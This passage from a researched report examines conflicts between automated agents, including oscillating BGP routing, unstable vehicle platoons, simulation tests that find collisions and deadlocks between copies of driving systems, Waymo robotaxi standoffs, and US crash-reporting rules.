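| 6 | Network 3 falls back on its direct link | 1-0 | 2-1-0 | 3-0 |

After six changes the networks are back where they started, and the cycle repeats. A different starting point or order would not help, because no stable state exists. In a stable state, network 1 would use its direct link exactly when network 3 did not, network 2 exactly when network 1 did not, and network 3 exactly when network 2 did not. If network 1 uses its direct link, then network 2 does not, so network 3 does, and network 1 should therefore go through network 3, which is a contradiction. Assuming that network 1 does not use its direct link leads to a contradiction in the same way.

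When there are only two networks and each prefers to go through the other, there are two stable outcomes. In each, one network uses its direct link and the other goes through that network. But if both switch away from their direct links at the same moment, each loses the route it has just chosen, and both switch back. They can repeat this forever if they keep switching at the same time, like the two robots that keep choosing the same bay.

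Griffin and colleagues trace such trouble to a dispute wheel, a circle of networks in which each prefers a route through the next one to its own alternative. Without a dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable outcome, and their simplified model of BGP always reaches it. This remains true after any number of links fail. Some systems with a dispute wheel also settle, but less reliably. In one example, a single extra link keeps BAD GADGET stable, and the oscillation can start as soon as that link fails.

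This danger is hard to check for in advance. Griffin and colleagues proved that deciding whether a stable outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case. Operators also rarely publish their full rankings. Routers can temporarily ignore a route that changes too often, but this only slows the oscillation and doesn't show operators which rankings conflict.

In *Stable Internet routing without global coordination*, Gao and Rexford avoid the need to check everyone's rankings by limiting what each network may choose. Their conditions use the business relations between networks. A customer pays a provider to carry its traffic, while peers exchange traffic with each other, normally without payment. Routing settles if three conditions hold:

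- Every network prefers routes through its customers to routes through peers or providers.
- No network passes on a route that it learned from a peer or provider to another peer or provider.
- No network is indirectly its own provider, so a chain from customer to provider never leads back to its start.

These conditions rule out BAD GADGET. When destination 0 is a customer of all three networks, network 1 may prefer the route through network 3 to its direct link only if network 3 is also its customer. By the same rule, the other two networks' preferences require network 1 to be a customer of network 2, and network 2 to be a customer of network 3. Each network would then be indirectly its own provider, which the third condition forbids.

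Following the first two conditions is largely in a network's own interest, because it earns money by delivering traffic to its customers and would earn nothing by carrying traffic between two providers. Gao and Rexford observed that common practice already followed their conditions. But no single network can check the third condition, which concerns the internet as a whole. Griffin and colleagues add that rules based on payment may not make sense between networks owned by the same company.

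Real contracts do not always fit the three categories either. Feamster and colleagues describe a case from 2001, when the network PSINet stopped exchanging traffic with another network, AboveNet. To reach PSINet's customers again, AboveNet paid a third network, Verio, to carry traffic to PSINet and nowhere else. Verio had to treat AboveNet as a customer to pass on these routes. The Gao-Rexford conditions would then have required Verio to prefer AboveNet's routes to other destinations too, even if it had better ones, although the contract covered only traffic to PSINet.

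Feamster and colleagues found that if networks can rank routes independently and hide them from any neighbour they choose, guaranteeing stability essentially requires them to rank routes by length. If networks may prefer a route over one that is two steps shorter, some combination of rankings and hidden routes can make routing oscillate. A rule based on length would be easy to build into routers, but it would take away much of the freedom that operators want from BGP. The Gao-Rexford conditions give networks more freedom to rank routes, but in exchange they restrict which routes networks pass on and how they do business with each other.

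### Disturbances that grow along a line of cars

Automated cars can amplify a disturbance, as motorway drivers do when each brakes a little harder than the one ahead. The gain measures this growth as a car's drop in speed divided by that of the car in front. If the leader of a line briefly slows by 5 km/h and every follower has a gain of 1.1, the tenth follower slows by 5 × 1.1^10, or about 13 km/h. If the line was travelling at 100 km/h, the 32nd follower would have to stop. With a gain of 0.9, the tenth would slow by only 1.7 km/h.

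A line of cars is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass from car to car. *String stable integral control design for vehicle platoons with disturbances* (2020) defines this property as holding for a line of any length. In *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (2017), the limits on the disturbance also do not depend on the number of vehicles, so cars can join or leave without making the line unstable.

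A small delay can make a careful follower slow down more than the car ahead. If the leader slows from 100 to 95 km/h and stays at that speed, and the follower reacts one second later, the gap shrinks by about 1.4 metres. A follower programmed to keep a fixed distance must then drive slower than 95 km/h for a while to regain those 1.4 metres. The next car therefore has to respond to a larger drop in speed than the first follower did, even though the first follower controlled its distance as designed.

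The gain also depends on how quickly the speed changes, so a line of cars may absorb short jolts but amplify slow waves. *About strong string stability of a vehicle chain with time-headway control* (2018) explains that when cars try to keep a fixed distance and react only to their position relative to the car ahead, distance errors at some frequencies unavoidably grow from one car to the next. Better tuning can change which frequencies are amplified but cannot prevent the amplification.

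One solution is to let the distance depend on speed. With a constant time headway, each car aims for the distance d = r + Tv, where r is a fixed minimum distance, T is the headway in seconds and v is the car's speed. If T is one second, a car that slows by 5 km/h needs 1.4 metres less space. The follower lost the same distance by reacting late, so it does not have to drop below 95 km/h to restore the gap. With a headway of half a second, it would need only 0.7 metres less space and would still have to drop below 95 km/h to regain the other 0.7 metres.

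*Adaptive Estimation-Based Safety-Critical Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons* (2023) goes further and claims that any controller that keeps at least this distance is string stable, without communication between the cars. *Network Systems and String Stability* (2017) also requires the headway to be large enough. The 2017 version is safer to rely on, since the example above fails when the headway is shorter than the delay.

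Headway takes up road space. With r at 5 metres and T at one second, cars at 100 km/h drive about 33 metres apart. If each car is 5 metres long, a lane carries roughly 2,600 cars an hour. With a fixed distance of 10 metres between cars, it would carry about 6,700. Designers who want closely spaced lines of cars therefore have a reason to look for an alternative.

Communication can help, because cars that receive messages directly from the leader do not have to rely on a dip in speed that has already grown by the time it reaches them. According to *On Disturbance Propagation in Vehicular Platoons with Different Communication Ranges* (2022), a line of cars that keep fixed distances can be string stable if the leader broadcasts to every other car. But radio has a limited range, and messages take time to arrive. If no car's range covers the length of the line, string stability with fixed distances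 is no longer certain.

*Network Systems and String Stability* reaches a similar conclusion. A longer but limited range weakens the growth but doesn't end it, even if cars also react to the car behind. The two solutions work well together because a longer range reduces the headway the cars need.

These limits depend on the definition of string stability and on the controllers under study. *String stable integral control design for vehicle platoons with disturbances* proposes a controller that keeps fixed distances, reacts to the cars in front and behind, and is string stable under the paper's own definition. Some definitions consider only one disturbance at one car. *About strong string stability of a vehicle chain with time-headway control* treats this as the weaker requirement and also considers disturbances to every car at once. The stricter requirement is closer to conditions on a real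 motorway, where hills and wind affect all the cars.

### How often the conditions hold

These proofs don't show how often the conditions for failure occur in practice. Griffin and colleagues explained how conflicting rankings make routes oscillate, but they wrote in 2002 that nobody knew whether such conflicts caused any of the instability observed on the internet. Similarly, it is easy to describe four cars reaching a junction at the same instant, but finding out how often this happens would require watching many junctions.

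Safety guarantees also hold only if the agents satisfy the assumptions, so an engineer has to check whether real agents do. String stability is fairly simple to check, because the engineer can drive several cars in a line, slow the first and measure how much the others slow. Deadlock and symmetry are harder to test, since the outcome may depend on differences of a fraction of a second or a few centimetres.

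## Experiments with automated vehicles that meet each other

Researchers have looked for conflict between automated vehicles both in simulation and on real roads. In simulation, they run several copies of a complete driving system at the same junction and search for situations that end in a collision or a deadlock. On real roads, they drive a line of cars with adaptive cruise control, which controls only speed and following distance, and measure whether a small change in speed grows along the line.

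### Why scripted traffic hides the problem

Scripted vehicles never give way, and even traffic that can react cannot replace a second automated car. In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, a learned model controls one car and rule-based policies control all the others, so the model never interacts with a car that makes decisions the way it does.

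In *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software* (2023), Huai, Chen and colleagues show that testing with simple traffic can be misleading. They used Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, to drive one car among vehicles that kept a constant speed and ignored traffic rules and other road users. In 240 hours of testing, they recorded 1,109 scenarios with collisions, all caused by the simple vehicles. In 1,097 of these, a vehicle hit Apollo's car from behind as the car waited at a stop line or drove normally. In the other 12, a vehicle broke a traffic rule that Apollo had predicted it would obey.

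The researchers built this traffic themselves from vehicles that could not brake, so the result overstates the weakness of better simulators. Still, a developer would learn very little from those 1,109 scenarios about how Apollo behaves towards a driver who is also trying to avoid a crash.

Tests with pre-programmed traffic can also miss collisions. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two cars that have the same starting points and destinations in each test. The automated car avoids the other car when that car is pre-programmed, but when both are automated, each adjusts its path in response to the other and they collide.

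### Copies of one driving system

Huai and colleagues' method, DoppelTest, replaces the simple vehicles with more copies of Apollo. A coordinating program reads each copy's position, heading and speed and passes this data to the other copies as if their own sensors had detected it. Each copy therefore has the exact positions of the others, but not their planned movements.

A genetic algorithm chooses the routes, starting times, pedestrians and traffic lights for each test. It keeps the most promising tests and varies them, favouring those in which road users come close together, their paths cross, the cars make many different decisions, and something goes wrong. The researchers ran it on a map of a street in Sunnyvale, California, with one junction controlled by traffic lights and another by stop signs.

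The search produced 165 scenarios with a collision or another violation. The researchers discarded the 42 in which a pedestrian had walked into a slow car that had the right of way, and traced the other 123 to eight kinds of bug in Apollo. Of these 123, 40 had little to do with other cars: a car ran a stop sign (33) or a red light (5), or failed to find a route (2). The other 83 were collisions. In about half of them, Apollo reacted too late when another road user changed direction.

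One of the collisions involved three cars:

1. Car A was stationary. Car B moved into the oncoming lane to pass it, saw car C approaching, and stopped on the centre line to let C through.
2. C treated B as a fixed obstacle and began to go round it through the opposite lane. It found A in the way and stopped on the centre line too.
3. B saw that C had stopped and continued back into its own lane. By then A was driving along that lane at 36 km/h, and B hit it.

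B made a clear mistake when it ignored A. But B was in that position only because B and C had each stopped in response to another car, and C's stop then prompted B to continue.

Huai and colleagues argue that a collision between two copies always reveals a bug, because at least one copy must have broken a rule or made a poor decision. This view makes it easy to assign responsibility, but it rules out collisions in which both cars made reasonable decisions. The bugs they found were still useful, and Apollo's developers accepted their fix for one of the eight kinds.

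Cavaleri and colleagues designed a method called EVITA to find a wider variety of encounters. EVITA counts an interaction when another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign is the likely reason a car changed its planned path. It then favours tests with many different interactions and few cars. In tests of Apollo on the Sunnyvale map, EVITA found 53 collisions and DoppelTest found 30, although the two methods produced a similar number of interactions. When the researchers grouped the collisions by point of impact, speed and angle, EVITA's fell into 14 types and DoppelTest's into 4.

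They also tested FrenetiX, a research program that plans a car's path, on five motorway and suburban layouts. EVITA again found more types of collision on every layout. In both sets of tests, most collisions happened at a relative speed of around 10 or 20 km/h, so many of them would probably be minor.

### Searching for deadlock

DoppelTest and EVITA look for collisions and broken traffic rules, so they can miss two cars that wait for each other safely and legally. STCLocker, the method of Cheng and colleagues, looks for circles in the wait-for graph instead. A driving system normally doesn't report what a car is waiting for, so STCLocker infers it from how the cars move. It draws an arrow from car A to car B if two things are true:

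- A has been practically stationary for five seconds.
- The path that A was about to take overlaps in space and time with the path that B is likely to take.

STCLocker predicts both cars' paths from their recent movements. It then varies the tests to make a deadlock more likely. For example, if car A reaches the point where the paths cross six seconds after car B, then in the next test A starts three seconds earlier and B three seconds later, so that they should arrive together. If the paths don't cross, STCLocker adds a car whose route crosses the others, and removes existing cars if there are too many.

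Timing had a large effect on the number of deadlocks. In tests of a driving system called Roach, STCLocker flagged an average of 65.4 deadlocks over five searches when starting times were adjusted, and 37.4 when they were not. This fits the theory that cars that are driving correctly can come to a standstill because they arrive at nearly the same time.

The researchers tested Roach, which makes its driving decisions with a learned model, and OpenCDA, which consists of separate modules and lets cars exchange messages. Both drove in CARLA, an open-source simulator, on four road layouts: a crossroads, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge. Each test had at most about six automated cars, and each search lasted two hours per layout. For comparison, they also ran random tests and a version of DoppelTest adapted to CARLA.

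STCLocker flagged a total of 188.2 deadlocks across the two systems, while DoppelTest, the better of the two alternatives, flagged 58.8. The researchers watched recordings of the flagged cases and confirmed about half of those from STCLocker.

| Search method | Roach: flagged | Roach: confirmed | OpenCDA: flagged | OpenCDA: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6 | 5.4 | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 | 52.6 | 29.2 |
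| STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 | 122.8 | 48.2 |

STCLocker's advantage is smaller when only confirmed deadlocks are counted, which is the better measure. On OpenCDA, it flagged 2.3 times as many deadlocks as DoppelTest but found only 1.7 times as many confirmed ones. The false alarms also show how hard it is to recognise a deadlock from outside. A simple timer that flagged any car stuck for too long did even worse, as the researchers confirmed only 46% of its alarms for Roach and 20% for OpenCDA.

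Cheng and colleagues conclude from the flagged cases that Roach cooperates better than OpenCDA. But the two systems had almost the same number of confirmed deadlocks in STCLocker's tests, so the evidence for this conclusion comes mainly from the random tests, in which OpenCDA had four times as many confirmed deadlocks as Roach.

Communication did not prevent deadlock. In one case at the motorway merge, an OpenCDA car slowed down to join a group of cars while the group's leader slowed down to avoid it, and both got stuck. The researchers suggest that OpenCDA's rules for cooperation depend too much on the order in which the cars make their decisions. The experiment doesn't show whether messages help or harm, because Roach and OpenCDA differ in many other ways. Running OpenCDA with and without its messages would be a better test.

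These counts do not measure how often deadlocks would occur on the road. Random tests took about 57 seconds on average, so eight hours of searching allowed roughly 500 of them. About 1% ended in a confirmed deadlock for Roach and about 4% for OpenCDA. STCLocker's tests took about 71 seconds each, which allowed roughly 400, and about 12% ended in a confirmed deadlock for each system. The software and road layouts were the same, so the increase came from how the researchers chose the tests.

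Even the 1% and 4% figures would be poor estimates for a real street, because the random tests also put several automated cars in a small area at once. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how often robotaxis meet this way.

Such deadlocks can also involve more than two cars. *Drivora* (2026), which presents a platform for testing driving systems, includes a deadlock between three cars that run the same software. The example demonstrates what the platform can find, not how often deadlocks occur.

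### Mixed software and deployed robotaxis

In each of these experiments, all the automated cars ran the same software. Cavaleri and colleagues write in their conclusion that their work extends testing to vehicles from different manufacturers, but they never put Apollo and FrenetiX in the same test.

Experiments with copies of the same driving system don't show whether mixed traffic would be better or worse. Cars from different makers are less likely to make the same move at the same time, but they may follow conflicting conventions.

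*Ego2Flow* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a mixed test. It built simulated maps of parts of six American cities and used each driving system in two settings. In one, the system drove every car. In the other, it drove about 30% of them, and a simple controller that comes with CARLA drove the rest. *Ego2Flow* measured the effect on traffic as a whole, including delays, collisions and hard braking.

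They also tested how much a slowdown grows among the following cars. A separate car at the front braked sharply, and the researchers divided the largest drop in speed among the followers by the leader's drop. They converted this ratio, x, into a score of 1/(1 + x), so a score of 0.5 means that the worst-affected follower slowed as much as the leader. A simple rule-based controller scored 0.52, while three learned driving systems scored between 0.15 and 0.24. A score of 0.15 corresponds to a follower losing between five and six times as much speed as the leader, though this conversion is approximate because the published scores are averages.

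This looks like severe string instability, but a follower that brakes for a different reason would also raise the ratio. The rule-based controller received exact information from the simulator, whereas the learned systems had to interpret sensor data, so perception errors may explain part of the gap. The published scores also average the two settings, so readers cannot tell from them whether mixing the software helped.

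The comparison supports the case against testing cars only one at a time. LEAD, the best of the three learned systems overall, does well in tests of a single car but scored 54 out of 100 for its effect on traffic, compared with 72 for the rule-based controller.

It is uncertain how closely these simulated cars resemble deployed robotaxis. Apollo is the most realistic, since Huai and colleagues describe it as production-grade, while OpenCDA and FrenetiX are mainly research tools. Robotaxi companies don't normally publish their driving software, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests on it.

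The DoppelTest and STCLocker experiments also gave every car the exact positions of the others. Small errors in position and timing can cause a standoff or break a tie, so real cars could get stuck more or less often than the simulated ones. The simulations show that driving systems that work well on their own can fail when they meet copies of themselves, so developers have good reason to run such tests on their own software. These results don't establish that cars from Waymo or any other company have the same faults.

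### Cruise control on real roads

Adaptive cruise control lets researchers test automated controllers in cars that anyone can buy. It adjusts a car's speed to keep a chosen distance from the car ahead, while the driver steers. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 models from two makers in more than 1,200 miles of driving. All seven amplified disturbances at both the closest and the widest following distances the driver could select.

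The researchers could not see the makers' code. They had each car follow a leader that changed speed in a planned way, recorded both cars by satellite positioning, and fitted a formula to the follower's behaviour:

acceleration = k₁(s − r − Tv) + k₂(u − v)

Here s is the gap to the car ahead, v is the follower's speed and u is the leader's speed. As in the earlier formula for following distance, r is a fixed minimum distance and T is the headway. The first term corrects the gap, and the second corrects the difference in speed. The numbers k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts to each. The full model also includes a delay before the car responds to the leader, which the researchers estimated at between 0.15 and 0.99 seconds.

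The delay alone does not explain the instability. Suppose it were zero, and the leader's speed rose and fell in a regular wave of frequency ω. The follower's gain would then satisfy

gain² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₂ + k₁T)²ω²).

This never exceeds 1 if k₁T² + 2k₂T is at least 2. With the researchers' fitted values, that sum is between 0.3 and 0.9 for all seven models at both settings. Even if they reacted instantly, these cars would amplify slow waves because they respond too weakly for the distance they keep.

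The same calculation shows why a long headway alone does not make a car string stable. One of the cars, a full-size sedan, had a headway of about two seconds at its widest setting. To be string stable at that setting, assuming no delay, it would have had to react to speed differences almost three times as strongly as it did.

The researchers confirmed the result with a line of eight cars. An automated test vehicle led seven sedans of this model, all set to the closest following distance, and slowed from 50 to 44 mph (80 to 71 km/h). Each follower braked harder than the car ahead. The last one slowed by 25 mph, about four times as much as the leader, which works out to an average increase of about 23% per car. It dropped below the minimum speed for its cruise control, so its driver had to take over.

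This is direct evidence that automated controllers on sale to the public can amplify each other's reactions. It is more convincing than a simulation, and the fitted model predicted a smaller slowdown than the one that occurred. But the researchers tested only one car model in a long line, and only at its closest following distance. For most of the other car models, simulations suggested that disturbances grow more slowly at the widest setting. The cars are also now eight years old, so the result may not hold for current models.

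The experiment doesn't show that cruise control makes traffic worse, because human drivers also amplify disturbances and Gunter and colleagues didn't test any for comparison. They point out that commercial systems might do better than people. An earlier study of a luxury electric car found that its cruise control was string unstable, but simulations suggested that it could reduce some disturbances in lines of up to 15 cars. To settle the question, researchers would have to test human drivers and cruise control behind the same lead car, with the same slowdown.

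An automated car can also reduce stop-and-go waves if it is designed to. In a ring-track experiment that Gunter and colleagues cite, and that several of them worked on, a single automated car eliminated the waves in the traffic around it. So automation can make traffic smoother or less stable, depending on how the controller reacts to the car ahead.

A ring track is an easy place to show this because no other cars can join and each wave keeps returning to the automated car. The CIRCLES project tested the same idea on a motorway near Nashville, using 100 vehicles to try to damp waves in ordinary traffic. Results from an open road are more relevant to everyday driving but harder to interpret, since researchers cannot repeat the same rush hour without the test vehicles.

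## Incident reports: automated vehicles that block or hit each other on public roads

Since 2023, reporters, residents and companies have documented about half a dozen cases of driverless cars in ordinary service blocking, hitting or disturbing another automated machine. All but one involve only Waymo cars, apparently without injury to anyone. Most of the evidence is residents' videos and short company statements, which show what the cars did but rarely why. Companies' crash reports to the US government are more exact, but companies do not have to report standoffs.

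### Cases from 2023 to 2026

The earliest case is from San Francisco in February 2023, when two Waymo taxis stopped face to face on a street and then drove past each other, according to a photo caption in Newser's *Waymo Says It's Stopped the Overnight Honking* (2024). Each car may have been waiting for the other, but that can't be confirmed from a photograph.

For weeks in the summer of 2024, Waymo cars kept residents of San Francisco's SoMa district awake by honking at each other in a car park that the company rented for overnight use. ABC7 News' *Waymo shares new details on honking robotaxis in SF* (2024) reports Waymo's explanation that the noise came from software meant to prevent low-speed crashes. The software sounds the horn when another vehicle backs out of a parking space and comes too close. In this car park the reversing vehicle was often another Waymo, and heise online's *Honking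 in parking lots at night* describes the result as chain reactions.

A horn helps when the other driver hasn't looked, but a reversing Waymo had probably already detected the car behind it, so the warning achieved nothing. The same honking function would have seemed to work in a test with one automated car and one careless human driver. The cars seem to have reacted to movement rather than to each other's horns, so the honking was probably not an endless loop like the one between two servers.

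Waymo stopped the honking for a while with two software changes, according to Pena (2024), *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess*. The company also offered the residents ice cream, and one of its executives apologised to them on a livestream of the car park.

The one case that involves machines from two companies is a collision in Los Angeles on 27 December 2024 between a Waymo and a delivery robot from Serve Robotics. A TechCrunch article, which the public can read as AI Incident Database's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024), gives the date and the companies. Waymo's own report to the government, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives the sequence of events:

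1. The Waymo had a green light and was about to turn right. The robot was on the crosswalk of the street that the car was turning into, although the pedestrian signal was red.
2. The robot stopped in the leftmost lane, and the Waymo began to turn into the rightmost lane.
3. The robot set off again, and the front of the car hit it at 4 mph (6 km/h).

Waymo reported damage to both machines and no injuries. The sequence resembles two people who meet in a doorway, both stop, and then both step forward. But Waymo did not state whether the robot was steering itself or a person was controlling it remotely. If a person was, only one automated agent took part. The robot was also crossing against the signal, so at least one of the two machines was not operating correctly. For these reasons, the collision is a doubtful example of bot-bot conflict.

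On 6 December 2025, several Waymo cars blocked a dead-end residential street in San Francisco. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes a resident's video of two cars that appear to have hit each other and a third that came from the other direction and stopped. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* adds that a fourth was stuck behind the third. Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* reports that residents could not drive out until a Waymo employee arrived and one of the cars backed out of the way.

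This was probably not a deadlock, although most news reports called it a standoff. The fourth car was waiting for the third, and the third for the two that had touched. Those two were probably waiting for Waymo's staff, as one would expect after a collision. The wait-for graph is therefore a chain that ends with a person, not a cycle. A better rule for giving way might have prevented the contact, but it would not have freed the cars afterward. The contact is the part of the incident most likely to have been a conflict, but Waymo has not publicly explained how it happened.

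The largest group of cars was in Atlanta, where residents of a cul-de-sac in the north-west complained in May 2026 that Waymo cars kept driving in, circling and leaving. When the residents put up a free-standing sign to slow them down, a dozen or more cars piled up in front of it, according to BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*, which retells a CBS News report.

The sign was probably the first obstacle, but it cannot account for the whole pile-up, because each car that stopped also took up space that the next one needed to turn round. The same routing software presumably gave the cars similar instructions, so a route that would have been harmless for one car overloaded the street when a dozen followed it. The cars were competing for the same space, but they were not necessarily deadlocked, since the car nearest the exit may have been free to leave.

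In August 2026, Miami New Times reported the clearest case of mutual waiting, a standoff near Fifth Street and Alton Road in Miami Beach. The newspaper mentions no collision or obstacle, and the cars separated without help. Both details are consistent with the theory that identical cars in similar positions make the same choice.

### Events that only look like conflict

Two driverless cars can also hit or block each other for reasons unrelated to how they react to each other. One way to check is to ask whether the event would have gone much the same way if people had been driving all the cars but one.

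Two driverless Waymos collided in Phoenix in November when a truck hit one that was waiting at a traffic light and pushed it into the other, which was waiting in the next lane. Waymo said the truck was going more than 80 mph (129 km/h) on a 35 mph road, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*. One person suffered life-threatening injuries, and two others went to hospital with less serious ones. *Video shows crash with 2 Waymos in Arizona that injured 3* describes surveillance video of the truck driving into the stopped cars.

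A crash in nearby Tempe on 18 January 2026 was similar. A sedan ran a red light and hit another car, and both slid into two Waymos, according to police and Waymo statements in FOX 10 Phoenix's *2 Waymo's involved in multi-vehicle collision in Tempe, suspected DUI driver arrested*. All three people in the car that the sedan hit went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. A count of crashes involving two Waymos would include both events, just as a count of reverts on Wikipedia includes routine maintenance.

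Traffic jams are harder to classify. California Insider reports that on 16 April 2024, six Waymos blocked a motorway on-ramp in San Francisco, and drivers behind them got out and moved traffic cones to get past. The cones had probably stopped each Waymo separately. On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymos got stuck in the same city after a fireworks display, some for so long that their batteries ran out. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* attributes this to traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures, which would have trapped human drivers too.

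During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, driverless cars stopped at dark traffic lights and in the middle of junctions, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. This may count as a conflict if some of the cars blocked others, but not if they all stopped only because the lights were out.

Waymo's cars also share a remote staff who help them. Suppose that ten employees can each answer one request a minute. If cars send 12 requests a minute, the queue grows by two every minute, and after half an hour a new request waits six minutes. Each car that asks for help then delays the others, so cars would be in conflict even if they were on opposite sides of the city. News reports of stationary cars are not enough to tell these two explanations apart.

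### Who was delayed or hurt

The conflicts between automated vehicles caused minor harm. They disturbed some people's sleep, delayed others, and damaged a delivery robot. The blocked dead-end street could have caused the most harm, because there was no other way in by road. An ambulance crew might have had to continue on foot or wait for Waymo's employee. There are no reports that any of these conflicts held up an emergency vehicle.

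In Austin, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in which three people died, including the gunman, and 14 were injured. BGR reports that the car crept forward, stopped again, and then turned into a car park. It mentions no other automated car.

Single cars have also caused worse crashes. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto the US 101 motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge, which that car was not qualified to use. It stopped in the right-hand lane. A little over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres) onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*.

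So far, a single car stopping in an unsafe place has been a greater danger than two cars blocking each other, though a standoff can also leave cars in unsafe places.

### What companies must report

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply if the automated driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

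The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A vehicle can count as involved without touching anything if its steering, braking or other behaviour contributed to someone else's impact. A standoff that leads to no such impact is not a crash, however long it lasts.

| What happens | What the order requires |
|---|---|
| The cars wait for each other without touching | No report, even if they block an ambulance |
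| One car bumps the other but causes no damage or injury | No report |
| One car hits the other and causes damage of up to $1,000 | A report on the car that did the hitting, by the 15th of the next month |
| The damage is likely to exceed $1,000 | A report by the 15th of the next month |
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or a tow truck removes a car | A report within five days |

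The deadlines start when the company learns of the crash, and a news report counts as notice. A company that fails to report may have to pay up to $27,874 per violation per day. Under these rules, Waymo had to report the contact on the dead-end street if it left even a scratch.

Before June 2025, companies had to report crashes with any amount of damage. Under the new rules, they can leave out many minor crashes in which another driver hits a robotaxi, but must still report those in which the robotaxi hits something. Waymo (2025) objects in the release notes to its safety data that this difference makes it impossible to compare its rate of minor crashes with that of human drivers. The change should matter less for collisions between two robotaxis, because in those one robotaxi normally hits the other.

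NHTSA's data do not distinguish crashes with other automated vehicles from crashes with human drivers, as California Insider points out. In the report on the delivery robot, the entry for what the Waymo hit is "Other, see Narrative". Researchers therefore have to read the free-text description, and companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential. If the two vehicles belong to different companies, both may file reports, and NHTSA only encourages the second company to mention the first one's report number. NHTSA warns that duplicate reports are one reason its totals can exceed the number of crashes.

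In 2026 NHTSA sought approval to keep these reporting requirements for another three years, but it declined commenters' proposals to broaden them. It explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that requiring reports of near misses would add to companies' work. It also declined to collect fleet mileage because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. NHTSA relies partly on consumer complaints and news reports to learn of other problems, and it can ask a company for more information during an investigation. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which may give the public another chance to comment.

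This approach makes sense for defects in single vehicles, since a serious defect will usually cause a reportable crash eventually. It works less well for standoffs, which can happen without a crash or a defect in either car. NHTSA would then learn of the problem only if somebody complained or filmed it.

### How often such events happen

No one seems to have published a rate of conflicts between automated vehicles, per mile or otherwise. The crash reports don't include one, and *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that companies don't have to report how far their cars drive. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by the insurance industry.

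Existing crash counts classify the other party by vehicle type. Waymo reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County between January and early October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Of these, 149 involved a passenger vehicle, 11 a heavy truck and two a first-responder vehicle. A second robotaxi would presumably count as a passenger vehicle, so the figures don't show whether any of the crashes involved two robotaxis.

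In its release notes, Waymo mentions one report that covers two of its own cars, one of which was legally parked. The report takes up two rows in the company's data up to March 2025. The special note suggests that such reports were rare. But a parked car takes no part in a conflict, and Waymo does not say in the notes whether a third vehicle caused the crash.

Researchers could produce a better count of collisions from public data. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year on crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. At one report a minute, a person could read a year's descriptions in about 90 hours and pick out the crashes that involved a second automated vehicle. They would then have to exclude cases like the one in Phoenix.

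Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or opened an airbag. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period. In 72 of the crashes, another road user ran into the Waymo, and the reviewers attribute the crashes overwhelmingly to mistakes by human drivers. This suggests that conflict between automated cars caused at most a small share of serious crashes over those months.

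Standoffs are much harder to count. Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis have driven more than 220 million miles. Counting the 2023 photograph and the events on the dead-end street, in Atlanta and in Miami Beach, there are four possible conflicts on the road, or one per 55 million miles. The true rate is almost certainly higher, because most standoffs that end within seconds would not make the news.

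Miles are also a poor measure of exposure to standoffs, because one robotaxi may drive all day without meeting another, while two that share a depot may meet dozens of times. A more useful rate would be the number of standoffs per thousand encounters between automated cars. Outsiders cannot calculate this rate, but Waymo probably could from its logs.

No standoff or collision between a Waymo and a car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, seems to have become public. This is only weak evidence that the two fleets drive near each other without conflict, because they have had few chances to meet. Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi has driven just over 3 million miles since the company opened its service in Las Vegas, according to Axios. If both fleets had driven all their miles in one city and met at random, two Waymos would have met about 37 times for each time a Waymo met a Zoox. If every encounter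 carried the same risk, four conflicts between Waymos would correspond to about 0.1 conflicts between a Waymo and a Zoox. Even if mixed encounters were five times as risky, the most likely number of cases so far would still be zero.

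## Measurements and post-mortems from networks: error loops and the 2025 AWS outage

Anyone can test an internet server by sending it a message and recording the reply, but outsiders cannot count how often robotaxis block each other because only the companies have the logs. In January 2024, Pan and colleagues tested about four million server addresses this way and estimated that roughly 300,000 servers could get into an endless exchange of messages with another server.

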